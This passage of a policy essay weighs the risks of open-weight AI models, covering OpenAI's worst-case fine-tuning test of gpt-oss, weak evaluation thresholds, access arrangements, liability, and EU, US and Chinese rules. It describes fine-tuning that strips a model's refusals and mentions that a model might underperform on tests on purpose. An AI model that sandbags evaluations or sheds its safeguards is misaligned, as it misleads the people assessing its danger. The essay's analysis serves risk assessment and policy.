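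Sanfilippo himself considers a virus released by a few individuals one of the two greatest dangers from AI. He doubts that open models can contribute to it yet, and he expects data filtering to keep later ones safe, partly because a model can read only a limited amount of new material at once. This reason holds only if the limit lasts for years after release, while people find better ways to give models the material that was filtered out. He also warns that slowing AI down could lead to deaths by delaying medical discoveries. This is a reason to keep developing AI, but researchers can also use closed models to look for new medicines.

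His deepest objection is that a few chief executives, whom nobody chose for the task, are making decisions for all of humanity. He wants an international safety organisation to judge whether models are safe enough. The same objection applies to publishing weights, because a company that releases an expert-level model makes a permanent decision for everyone. Greenblatt thinks such releases might do more good than harm, but he would still regard one as an aggressive act by the company unless somebody impartial, such as a representative citizens' assembly, had made the decision.

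## Testing before release and limited access

A developer can decide whether to release each model's weights without settling whether open weights are good or bad in general. The developer alters a copy of the model in the ways the most capable misuser might, tests the copy, and publishes the original only if the copy stays below a set level of danger. Under this policy, the developer assumes that someone will remove the safeguards (premise 2) and that nobody can take the model back (premise 3), and tests premise 1 for each model.

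### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI published the first full example when it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know whether someone could fine-tune the model to the level OpenAI calls "High" in either biology and chemistry or computer security, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. A model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. This threshold is close to Anthropic's CB-1.

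*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how researchers imitated a skilled team of attackers that could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests until it refused almost none, which barely reduced its general abilities. They then trained one copy further on biology, with a web browser, and another on hacking puzzles.

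Testing the released version is not enough. In these tests, the released model scored about zero on a set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, while the altered copy did better than human experts, who scored roughly 20%. But the altered copy remained worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness.

The researchers compared the altered copy with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High. The copy scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit knowledge and lower on the other internal biology tests. On four tests run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. On most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss. In computer security, no version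 of gpt-oss beat o3, and no model got through any of the simulated networks without hints.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model had not reached the High level, and the company published the weights. According to the study, the release might add a little to the biological capabilities of open models but would not significantly advance the frontier.

The researchers did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they underestimated what an attacker could get out of those models and probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. Other flaws in the study could make gpt-oss look safer than it was: the training sets were small, the tools were basic, and the researchers did not try training the model on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data.

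METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method at OpenAI's request. It did not assess the model's overall abilities or judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI relied on a "moving target" that was tied to its own framework and had no outside oversight. METR's review only partly answers this objection, because OpenAI still set the threshold and decided whether to release the weights. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable tests.

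### What has changed since August 2025

The finding about computer security is out of date. In 2025 none of the tested models could get through a simulated network unaided, but by October 2026 Epoch AI had reported that an open-weight model could write working attacks on Firefox.

The finding about biology is also dated. A month before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI was already treating one closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, and Anthropic has since treated several models as above CB-1. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in biology, as they do in hacking, a developer repeating OpenAI's test on a leading open model now could well get the opposite result. According to the study, even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

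It is also harder to establish that more capable models are safe to release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, cites Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. After extensive tests, the company could not confidently rule out that the model would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. It warned that it might soon be "difficult or impossible" to rule out that a model had reached its next threshold. Once a model outscores experts on most of the available tests, the developer can no longer judge from a high score how dangerous the model is. A developer in doubt can release a closed model behind strong filters and monitor its use, but the developer of an open-weight model has to decide before it has seen anyone use the weights.

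### What a test can miss

David Krueger, a machine learning professor, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Zhang quotes him in support of more careful testing. A test covers only some questions, tools and ways of altering the model, and an attacker may find others. A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, as one of Greenblatt's readers feared.

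Even an accurate test measures only what a model can do at the time of the test. The weights stay the same, but people keep improving the search tools, training data and software they use with them, and computing gets cheaper. A developer can allow for this by setting its threshold well below the level it fears, but nobody knows how large the margin should be. OpenAI's researchers tried several additional ways to improve the model's hacking, and none raised its score by more than four percentage points. That result is mildly reassuring about the methods of 2025, but it is little evidence of what people will be able to do with the same weights in 2028.

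The result also depends on which attacker the testers have in mind. Zhang proposes that developers specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and available time before testing begins, much as medical researchers register the plan of a trial in advance. Time is especially important for open-weight models, because an attacker can keep working on a private copy for years.

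OpenAI assumed a rich and skilled attacker. In its safety report on Code World Model, an open-weight programming model, Meta instead assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, so it left out malicious fine-tuning. That assumption fits many of the people premise 1 is about, but it doesn't account for an expert who removes the safeguards for fun and posts the result.

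Small details of a test's design can affect how well a safeguard appears to work. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) re-examined two defences, including TAR, and found that slight changes to the original experiments made the defences much less effective. It warns that flawed tests can give developers and policymakers a false sense of security.

### Thresholds that drift

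A developer can test whether its model exceeds a fixed level of danger, or how much danger it adds beyond existing open models, which is called marginal risk. OpenAI did both, and gave marginal risk more weight than in its earlier releases because it could not intervene once the model was out.

The comparison with existing models gets easier to pass as those models improve, so after one company carelessly releases a dangerous model, every later developer can use it to justify releasing an equally dangerous one. OpenAI's study warns that a series of releases could push open models to high or critical levels even if no single release is a large step.

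A fixed threshold doesn't drift, but once somebody publishes a model above it, careful developers must withhold models that would add little risk, while people who want to do harm use the one already available. One compromise is to measure every release against the same baseline, such as what novices achieve with the internet alone, and to report the marginal risk separately, so that the total risk can't grow unnoticed. However, it may be difficult to find a baseline that all developers accept, and testing people is slower than testing models.

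Most developers take far less care than this. Paskov and colleagues found that only one of 37 model families met all their standards. They argue that existing evaluation practices, designed largely for closed models, don't account for risks specific to open weights. Many of the other 36 families may be too weak to be dangerous, but the public has little evidence either way.

Tests skipped before release are hard to make up for later. People publish thousands of altered versions, and Casper and colleagues point out that testing how each one holds up to tampering is expensive because every attempt requires more fine-tuning. They add that platforms such as Hugging Face already struggle to find and remove models that break their rules.

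### Arrangements between open and closed

If a model fails the test or the result is unclear, the developer can still offer some of what people want from open weights. The table shows how well each arrangement preserves three benefits listed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026): study by outsiders, adaptation and privacy.

| Arrangement | Studying the model's internal workings | Adapting the model | Keeping data private | Can the developer still withdraw it? |
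|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | Yes, but later | Yes, but later | Yes, but later | Only until release |
| Smaller version | Yes, though findings may not apply to the large model | Yes | Yes, even on a laptop | No |
| Filtered version | Yes, except for the missing subject | Yes, except for the missing subject | Yes | No |
| Weights for vetted researchers | Yes, for those approved | Yes, for those approved | Yes, for those approved | Only if nobody leaks them |
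| Fine-tuning on the developer's servers | Very little | Within the developer's limits | No | Yes |
| Scheduled, tested releases | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only until release |

Delaying the release of a model's weights still delivers all the benefits eventually. It gives defenders time, and if the developer first offers access to the model without releasing the weights, it can see how people try to use the model before making an irreversible decision. But delay only postpones the risk unless the developer is prepared to cancel the release, which becomes harder once customers expect the weights.

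In August 2026, Meta published a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, and delayed the weights of the larger Muse Spark 1.2, which it promised within weeks, according to Financial Express' *Meta launches AI model that runs on your PC*. Meta made Glimmer, which has 30 billion weights and runs on a laptop, by distillation from the larger model. Its model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, rates its chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. Small models made this way still need testing, because distillation can pass on dangerous knowledge along with useful skills. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Meta released the newer Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would publish the weights.

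A smaller model suits a clinic that wants to summarise records privately. A drug company that needs the best available reasoning might be better off with a large model whose developer has filtered out dangerous virology. A vaccine researcher would need a model that keeps the virology but is available only to approved people.

Özcan and colleagues suggest that developers might one day give the weights of some models only to verified users for approved purposes, as hospitals restrict access to medical databases. But one leaked copy turns limited access into open release. If a developer sent the weights to 200 laboratories, and each had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18%. Meta offered its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted it online within about a week.

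Developers avoid that danger by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting people fine-tune the model there. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) records that OpenAI offered this for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and Google for several Gemini models. NTIA notes that a developer offering this service can inspect what customers send and add examples that preserve the safeguards. Those precautions don't work reliably on a model whose weights are public. A business that fine-tunes a model on the developer's servers gets most of the customisation it wants, but its data passes through another company's machines, and it has to find a replacement if the developer retires the model.

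Researchers lose more from limited access. CSET's *The Use of Open Models in Research* examined how scientists used open and closed models in published papers. Those using closed models did almost nothing except send prompts and study the answers. Most studies that fine-tuned a model or examined its internal workings in detail needed the weights. Greenblatt thinks these kinds of research may help prevent an AI takeover, so current fine-tuning services would preserve little of the benefit he cares about most. A developer could preserve more by letting approved researchers run their own experiments on its machines, where they could access the model's internal signals but not copy the weights. That would take more staff and better security than selling an ordinary service.

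### Legal protection in exchange for open releases

Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that Congress protect American AI companies from competition law when they cooperate against theft and distillation. The companies want to cooperate, but the law can punish rivals for working together. In return for the protection, they would commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

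The schedule matters because developers building products on open models want to know that a successor is coming. The Manhattan Institute thinks uncertainty about successors is a chief reason they choose Chinese models. Public weights also let many hosting companies compete, which pushes the price towards the cost of computing. The arrangement would therefore keep nearly all the benefits of openness for the models that passed.

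The Manhattan Institute concedes that few models would be suitable, because each release must be good enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and of little use to anyone trying to copy the company's best work. There might be no suitable models at all. Chinese open models trail the American frontier by roughly four months, so an American company would have to publish a model no more than about four months behind its best. If the leading Chinese model were already above a fixed danger threshold, a model that beat it at everything would fail the test. A filtered model could still pass if it were better at programming but lacked knowledge of virology. Otherwise, the evaluator could approve a competitive model only by comparing it with what was already public, and the threshold would no longer be fixed.

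If a company lost its legal protection whenever a model failed a test, it would have a strong reason to prefer lenient evaluators. The company should therefore keep its protection after an honest failure, and someone else should choose the evaluator.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act is the main binding law that covers open-weight models. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first attempt worldwide at a binding, risk-based regulatory framework. Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them.

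*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) explains that EU law exempts models under free and open-source licences from most of its obligations, unless they pose "systemic risk". The developer of a model that poses such a risk must test it, assess and reduce the risks, and protect it against cyberattacks, whether or not the weights are public. The duties apply to any model available in the EU, including one that a Chinese company posts on Hugging Face.

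The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Kimi K3 has about 104 billion active weights, so by the usual rule it would reach this level after

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 104 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹³ tokens,

or about 16 trillion, which is an ordinary amount of training data for a large model. Constantin puts it simply: the exemption stops where frontier models start. This also settles part of a worry of De Gregorio's, that a loose reading of "open-source" would let risky models escape scrutiny. The most capable ones can't escape that way, however anyone reads the term. But compute is an imperfect guide, and an efficient model, perhaps one made by distillation, could be dangerous while staying below the threshold.

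The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Under the Act, it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which is a strong power over closed models but works for open ones only before release.

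The Act sets no level of ability above which publishing weights is illegal. A voluntary code of practice helps developers comply, and Özcan and colleagues report that it acknowledges that open models are hard to monitor after release. It encourages developers to focus on adding safeguards before release, documenting the model clearly, and telling users about the risks. A developer could do all this conscientiously and still publish a model that someone later makes dangerous.

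### The American position

The United States has no comparable federal law. President Biden's 2023 executive order set safety standards and reporting requirements for advanced AI, and led to NTIA's report on open weights in July 2024. The agency found too little evidence to justify restricting open models at that time, or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it, and be ready to act if the risks grew. This was sensible for the models of 2024, but it depended on continued monitoring.

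President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. The government's testing centre, CAISI, kept evaluating models through voluntary agreements with their developers. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) considers this no substitute for oversight with consequences. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to disclose how they manage risk, but disclosure doesn't stop them from releasing a model.

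In June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a voluntary federal testing programme, prompted partly by the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the government may obtain access to certain models within the 30 days before release. On 4 August officials told AI companies that the tests would not cover open-weight models, according to CNA's *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models*. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that Chinese open-weight models are also exempt.

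The programme thus leaves out open models, whose release nobody can reverse. A closed model may be acceptable because of its filters, but an equally capable open model has no lasting filters. Tests of closed models therefore don't show that open ones are safe, even if, as the programme's defenders could argue, open models trail closed ones and the government will usually have tested similar abilities a few months earlier. The programme also selects models for their hacking ability, so a model that excels at virology could never qualify. Xinhua reports that exempt models might face review if they make a leap in capability, which would help only if the review came before publication.

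National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross defended a flexible approach, saying that formal regulation would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. Detailed test questions do go out of date quickly, but a legal duty to test before release could remain current if the law let a technical body choose the tests.

Meta has instead proposed to strengthen its own process by giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*. The directors might restrain a chief executive who is impatient to release a model, but they would still answer to Meta's shareholders.

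### Testing every capable model by law

In July 2026 Dario Amodei, writing for Anthropic, proposed mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with weaker models from start-ups and universities exempt. He argued that tests, rather than assumptions made in advance, should establish whether an open model poses more risk and whether its developer can reduce it. He thought the idea was close to a consensus. About a week later, the White House exempted open models. On the same day, however, five Democratic senators asked for a law to make testing permanent for the most advanced American models.

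By October Anthropic had drafted a bill that would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and let in independent evaluators, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. The government could block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of human control. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, an evaluator who found such a danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would take the evidence to a federal judge.

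That procedure suits closed models better than open ones. A company can pause a closed model while the judge considers the case, but an open model's evaluation and hearing must both finish before the weights go online. The word "imminently" could also exclude the most important danger, because most of the deaths in Greenblatt's estimate come from a very large pandemic whose yearly chance is well under 1%. A judge could accept that estimate and still find that no deaths were imminent. A better standard for open weights would be how much a release adds to the chance of a catastrophe over the years people will use the model.

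The government would also need qualified evaluators. Hatheway points out that most researchers capable of testing frontier models work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power is in private hands. OpenAI used its own training system for its worst-case test and assumed a budget of millions of dollars. A public laboratory would need similar resources, or the right to use the developer's, to repeat such a test independently.

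Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation may be possible, because preventing biological weapons made with AI is in China's interest too.

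## Liability, export controls and releases from abroad

If one government makes its companies withhold a dangerous model, a company in another country can still publish an equally capable one, and people everywhere can download it. Chinese firms publish most of the largest open-weight models, so this problem most affects American and European policy.

Withholding a model still delays the risk when no other developer is ready to release a similar one. If the next developer is six months behind, the delay is six months, and perhaps longer, because rivals can't learn from unreleased weights. To achieve more than a delay, a government has to influence developers outside its territory.

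| Instrument | Whom it binds | Premise it acts on | Effect on a foreign release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Developers whose assets a court can seize | 5: it gives them a reason to keep dangerous weights closed | Little, unless the law also covers companies that host the model |
| Ban on using foreign models | Businesses and agencies at home | None | The weights stay online |
| Chip and computing controls | Chip sellers and data centres | 4: they give defenders more time | They may delay the next model |
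| Action against distillation | Customers of closed models | 4 and 5: it makes closed models harder to copy | It may delay or weaken the next model |
| Export controls on weights | Developers in the country that imposes them | 5: they can keep weights from leaving | They can stop it only if the developer's own government acts |
| International agreement | Developers in every country that joins | 5: it makes withholding worthwhile | It can prevent it, if every capable country joins |

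None of these instruments weakens premise 3. They can affect only models that nobody has published yet.

### Making developers pay for a catastrophe

In their preprint on the hackathon, Gopal and colleagues objected to how liability would probably work under the European AI Act, which was still a proposal in 2023. If a terrorist used an altered open-weight model to start a pandemic, the unknown person who had altered the model would be liable. They thought this unreasonable because altering a model is so cheap that its original developer should expect someone to do it.

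They took their alternative from nuclear power, where a plant's owner must pay for any damage the plant causes, even if the owner did nothing wrong. Applied to AI, it would work like this:

1. Lawmakers define a catastrophe by the number of deaths, the economic damage or both.
2. A developer that publishes weights becomes liable for any foreseeable catastrophe to which the model contributes, whoever carries it out. The same applies if an outsider steals the weights or an employee leaks them.
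3. The developer must insure itself against this liability, with severe criminal penalties for failing to do so.
4. Insurers have outside experts test the model and set the premium accordingly. A model that offers no feasible path to a catastrophe costs nothing extra to insure.

Insurers would have a financial reason to find out which models are dangerous, so the government would not have to decide. Developers would also pay premiums before any attack took place. Because the law would cover theft, closed developers would have a reason to improve their security, which would make premise 5 closer to true.

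Although victims would not have to show that the developer was careless, they would still have to prove that its model contributed to the attack, which would be difficult. Suppose the police find three open-weight models on an attacker's computer, one of them altered by an unknown person, along with a shelf of textbooks. Each developer could argue that the attacker would have succeeded without its model, and none would have a log of what the attacker asked. If the attacker had wiped the computer, there might be no evidence that AI was involved.

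Courts have dealt with a similar problem. In 1980 California's Supreme Court allowed a woman harmed by a drug her mother had taken to recover damages from several manufacturers in proportion to their market shares, because nobody could tell which company had made the pills. Lawmakers could adopt the same rule for AI models, but careful developers would then pay for harm caused by other developers' careless releases.

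Gopal and colleagues would also require evidence that the risk was known. A developer that tests its model thoroughly might produce that evidence against itself, while one that avoids testing could plead ignorance. Compulsory insurance would partly correct this, because an insurer would charge more for an untested model.

The size of the possible damage is a bigger problem for insurers. At the value Ryan Greenblatt put on each death, $1 million to $10 million, a pandemic that killed 30 million people would cost $30 trillion to $300 trillion. No insurer could pay that. If one release added 0.1% to the yearly chance of such a pandemic, even the lower figure would imply a fair premium of

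0.001 × $30 trillion = $30 billion a year.

Hardly any developer would publish at that price, which may be the right result if the estimate is right. But the estimate is partly guesswork, and insurers have no past claims to check it against. Gopal and colleagues would allow lawmakers to cap the liability, as the Price-Anderson Act does for American nuclear plants. With a cap of $10 billion, the premium for the same risk would be

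0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million a year,

which a large AI company would barely notice. The cap would make the risk insurable by charging the developer for one 3,000th of the expected damage at most.

An operator can also shut down a nuclear plant that turns out to be unsafe. The developer of a published model would need insurance for as long as anyone might use the weights, and could not lower the premium if better tools made the model more dangerous. A start-up might go bankrupt within a few years and leave its model uninsured.

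Foreign developers would be the hardest to hold liable. An American court could order a Beijing start-up to pay, but would struggle to collect if the company kept its money in China. Congress could instead make American hosting companies and model libraries liable for distributing uninsured weights. That would make the weights less convenient to obtain, but anyone could still download them from a site hosted abroad. Liability would therefore put the most pressure on the developers that are easiest to sue, and might leave open releases to foreign developers.

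### Where export controls can still act

Export controls can be forceful when a company still holds the weights, as the US government showed in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even someone living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. The department withdrew the order less than three weeks later. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticises the government's approach as volatile.

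The order took effect at once because the models ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. If the company had published the weights on 11 June, it could not have switched off copies running elsewhere. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes more generally that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but "only at the right chokepoints".

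Once weights are published, there is no chokepoint where a government can easily stop them from spreading, because they are easy to copy and downloads don't pass through customs. American export rules also generally exempt technology that is already public. The remaining chokepoints come earlier, when a developer obtains the chips, the computing time or a better model's outputs to build its next model. A government can also stop its own companies from sending weights abroad before publication. After release, the large machines needed to run the biggest models might serve as a weak chokepoint, but a smaller model can run on a laptop.

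### Chips and rented computing

Dario Amodei, writing for Anthropic in July 2026, put chip controls first among his alternatives to a ban on open models. He said the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them, and should crack down on smuggling. He mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for permanent military superiority or for repression. That fear applies whether or not the model has open weights, and he thinks the most dangerous one might be trained in secret. He says chip controls also help against misuse such as terrorism, but only indirectly, by making it harder for developers beyond the reach of American law to train models.

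The United States had already banned sales of its most advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to restrict such rentals. According to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, suppliers now need a licence to sell advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The limit is equivalent to about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Sales to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence. Data centres serving the restricted countries must identify their end users, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

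A rough calculation shows what this limit can and cannot prevent. Suppose each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so that 330 of them perform 3.3 × 10¹⁷. The newsletter ChinaTalk (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On 330 chips, such a run would take

2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (3.3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 6 × 10⁷ seconds,

or nearly two years. The example of tampering given earlier, which needed 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, would take about nine seconds. Controls on computing can therefore hold up a developer that wants to train a flagship model, but not someone who wants to alter a finished one.

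The rule may already be having an effect. Z.ai (Zhipu) had been expected to release GLM-5.5 in November, but VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the model was behind schedule and that one source thought the new restrictions could delay it until 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all access to computing abroad. Moonshot may not lose all access, because data centres already providing the service have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, and the department will judge each request separately.

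If the controls did lengthen the frontier lag from four months to ten, defenders who needed a month to find a new danger would have nine months to prepare instead of three. That would be too short to vaccinate the world, but Congress could pass a law on DNA screening in that time. It tightened the rules on dangerous germs within about eight months of the anthrax letters.

The gain could also be temporary. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more than their rivals on Nvidia chips abroad, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei to use Chinese chips. He called 2027 a critical year for learning whether those chips can sustain long training runs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the gap with American models to widen at first, but thinks switching to domestic chips could later make China's industry less vulnerable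 to such restrictions.

Enforcement is uncertain too. In 2024, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and the case was still open when the new rule appeared. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* cites CNN's report that the department, which has to enforce the rule, had resisted introducing it.

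### Action against distillation

Amodei also wants the government to deter industrial-scale distillation. Distillation takes little computing power, so it lets a developer get round part of the chip controls. He thinks it can bring Chinese models within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it.

How much Chinese developers owe to distillation is disputed. Anthropic has accused several of them of it. OpenAI has said that it disrupted an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning, and that some of the people involved had links to Moonshot. Moonshot has told Chinese media that Kimi K3 improved because of changes to its architecture, not distillation.

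According to Chan, blocking distilled data should soon slow updates to existing models, while limits on computing affect the long initial training of the next flagship. Distilled data mostly helps with post-training, the later stage that refines how a model performs particular tasks. A government that wanted to delay both kinds of release would need both policies.

So far American companies have mostly had to protect themselves from distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that the executive branch had adopted no comprehensive policy on distillation by mid-October. It also describes new defences at Anthropic, which now restricts customers from editing earlier parts of a conversation because such edits can draw out the model's reasoning. Such defences can't recover answers already collected. They also matter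 less once a capable open-weight model exists, because developers can run it privately and distil it as much as they like.

### Banning Chinese models in the United States

American officials considered several ways to act directly against Chinese developers in 2026. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

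The success of Kimi K3 in July revived the idea of restricting Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) summarises reporting that officials were considering limits on government purchases, cybersecurity warnings and other regulatory pressure, which would discourage companies from using Chinese models without forbidding it. It adds that putting a Chinese laboratory on the Entity List would effectively block American access to its technology. That seems doubtful for open weights, since the list mainly restricts exports to the listed company, and downloading its weights does not export anything to it.

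By mid-October, the US had not imposed a blanket ban or added any Chinese developer to the list over distillation. CTB with Zhou Zhou mentions procurement bans among the measures Washington was using. These bans apply to public bodies and perhaps their suppliers, but not to private users.

Amodei objects to a ban on business use because, as Axios quotes him, "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". This seems right. Such a ban would not deter someone planning to release a virus, but a company like Hugging Face, which used a Chinese model to investigate a break-in, would presumably obey it.

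A ban on Kimi K3 would do little to reduce the risk from weapons. A supporter could reply that if American hosting companies had to drop the model, an attacker with little money or skill would lose the easiest way to use it. Hosts in other countries would still offer it, though, and American investigators would find it harder to get those hosts' logs. A ban might make sense for other reasons, such as the fear of hidden flaws in software that public agencies depend on.

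### China's draft export rules

The Chinese government can do what the American government cannot, and stop a Chinese company before it publishes. On 16 October 2026 its ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI. A company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, if the model met any one of these conditions:

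- its training used at least 10²⁶ FLOP
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks in the world's top ten in certain respects.

The first condition would have covered no Chinese model released by 20 October, according to ChinaTalk. Kimi K3 would meet it only if trained on about 160 trillion tokens, ten times as many as it would need to reach the European Union's threshold. Chinese developers are short of computing power, and many use the mixture-of-experts design, which allows a model to be very large without needing much computation. A limit on total parameters would cover such models. ChinaTalk lists four with more than two trillion parameters, including Kimi K3, but points out that a developer could avoid the limit by making its model slightly smaller.

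The third condition is the vaguest. It covers overall performance, specialised skills, usage, safety and training efficiency, but does not specify whose rankings apply. A small model could need a licence because it was among the ten best at one narrow task, which in principle could be troubleshooting virology experiments.

The draft makes large exceptions for open technology. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that technology in the public domain would be exempt, and that companies could get "automatic authorization" to release restricted technology as open source. People abroad could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. But placing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, though the terms would be easier if the Chinese company owned the servers.

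This arrangement is backwards from a security standpoint, because a licence to one foreign cloud company, which could filter requests and keep logs, might face more scrutiny than publishing a model's weights for everyone. The government would still learn about a release before it happened and could presumably refuse to authorise it, but it is unclear whether it ever would. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) cites the Australian analyst Alex Colville, who doubts that anyone yet knows what the promised immediate clearance will mean in practice.

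The draft also treats cyber and biological risks differently. Its AI entries would prohibit exports of tools that write malicious code able to attack critical infrastructure or government systems, and require licences for some tools that search for software flaws. None of the AI entries that Akin lists mentions biology. Another part of the draft would ban exporting techniques for giving disease-causing microbes new abilities, but the ministries apparently have not yet considered what a published model could teach about those techniques.

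### What followed the draft

The announcement's registration requirement took effect immediately. Until the final catalogue is in force, a company must register with the commerce ministry before transferring any of the listed technologies abroad, which includes licensing a model's weights for foreign use. In *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns companies not to confuse registration with the licences, which are still only proposed. ChinaTalk could find no precedent for such interim registration and thinks Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license.

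Registration has not stopped Chinese companies from publishing. On 22 October, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing (*China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). In early November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is well above the two-trillion limit. ChinaTalk had predicted that companies might rush to release large models before the final rules, because models already public would be exempt.

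The consultation closed on 15 November, and China appears not to have issued a final catalogue by early December. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted by the law firm on 3 December, still describes the rules as a proposal.

Even so, some developers have become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba unveiled the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. These decisions came after the draft and fit its ban on tools for cyberattacks.

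The draft may not be the only cause. Alibaba can earn more from a model that customers can use only through its servers. Z.ai was already reviewing GLM-5.3 for security risks in August, two months before the ministries published anything. China's top economic planning agency also said in early November that it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers. Alibaba's decision does more for security than Tencent's or Moonshot's, because a company can still withdraw a model if it hasn't published the weights. Neither Tencent nor Moonshot is reported to have reduced its model's knowledge of virology.

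### What Beijing may be trying to do

The commerce ministry's explanation is partly about safety. Its spokesperson says in Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* that AI able to produce malicious code could threaten China and humanity as a whole if "non-state actors or malicious entities" obtained it. This is similar to the worry behind premise 1, but about hacking. The ministry also calls the revision routine and denies that it is aimed at any country.

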